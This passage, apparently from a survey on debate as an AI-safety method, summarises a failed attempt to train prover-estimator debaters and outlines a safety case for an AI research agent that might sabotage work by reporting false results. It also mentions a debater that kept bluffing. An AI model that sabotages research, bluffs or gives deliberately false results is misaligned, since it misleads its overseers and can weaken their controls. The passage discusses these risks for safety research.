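Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train debaters in prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob gives probabilities instead of naming a false step. Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. For questions from QuALITY, Alice began by claiming that a particular answer was correct, and a more capable AI model checked the last subclaim.

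Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Bob learned after each one and Alice after every fifth, so she had at most 20 updates. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his probabilities showed no steady improvement. Alice's average reward was usually negative, and her behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations.

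One transcript shows that the debaters had mastered little of the protocol. Alice's first subclaim didn't capture the claim above it, and the next had no direct connection to the first. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though he could see the original story. The theorem for this protocol doesn't cover such a debate, because it assumes that Alice can build a sound argument and Bob can estimate probabilities well.

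Guan and Hou describe the result as a collapse into uninformative strategies, and argue that it reflects a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn. Their measurements are stronger evidence that Alice failed to start learning. If she barely changes, the experiment can't show which strategy she would eventually settle on. They also departed from the theory by training Bob to match the checker's labels, while the original protocol rewards him for limiting Alice's gains.

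Guan and Hou acknowledge that their results don't refute prover-estimator debate. The results do show that much work remains after proving something about perfect or well-trained debaters. Guan and Hou suggest first making the checker's answers consistent, then training Bob on a fixed set of clear subclaims, and only later training both debaters together. They would test obfuscated arguments last, because their debates were too shallow to contain the long chains of reasoning that make such arguments difficult.

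### What a safety case would require of training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their 2025 sketch, Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. Their argument depends on four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
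- Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest while the company is using it.
- The company can tolerate occasional errors.

To support the first claim, developers would have to show that training had brought the debaters close to an equilibrium. Matches between different versions of the debaters are useful evidence, but they test only the strategies that training has found, so a debater may look unbeatable because its opponent has never tried the right reply. The sketch therefore also requires some guarantee that the model has explored widely enough, including arguments it might otherwise avoid.

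The second claim holds only if the protocol's equilibria are honest and the judge's errors don't overturn that result. The DeepMind experiment supports part of this for mathematics, since debate made the solver's answers more accurate. It gives less support for trusting everything the debaters say, because Bob continued to bluff. The experiment with misleading instructions is also only a mild test of dishonesty, because a model prompted to give wrong answers has no lasting reason to protect that behaviour from training.

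The third claim requires training to continue after the agent starts work. New research tasks may differ from those in training, and the agent could behave well on the old tasks but not the new ones. Continued debates would give developers a chance to find and correct such failures, but they take more resources and require judges who can keep assessing the work as its subject changes.

The fourth claim is necessary because training can at best make dishonest answers rare. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 research results and 0.1% are deliberately false. Ten false results may do little harm if other researchers repeat important experiments before relying on them. But if a single false result could lead the company to switch off its security controls, a rate of 0.1% would be far too high.
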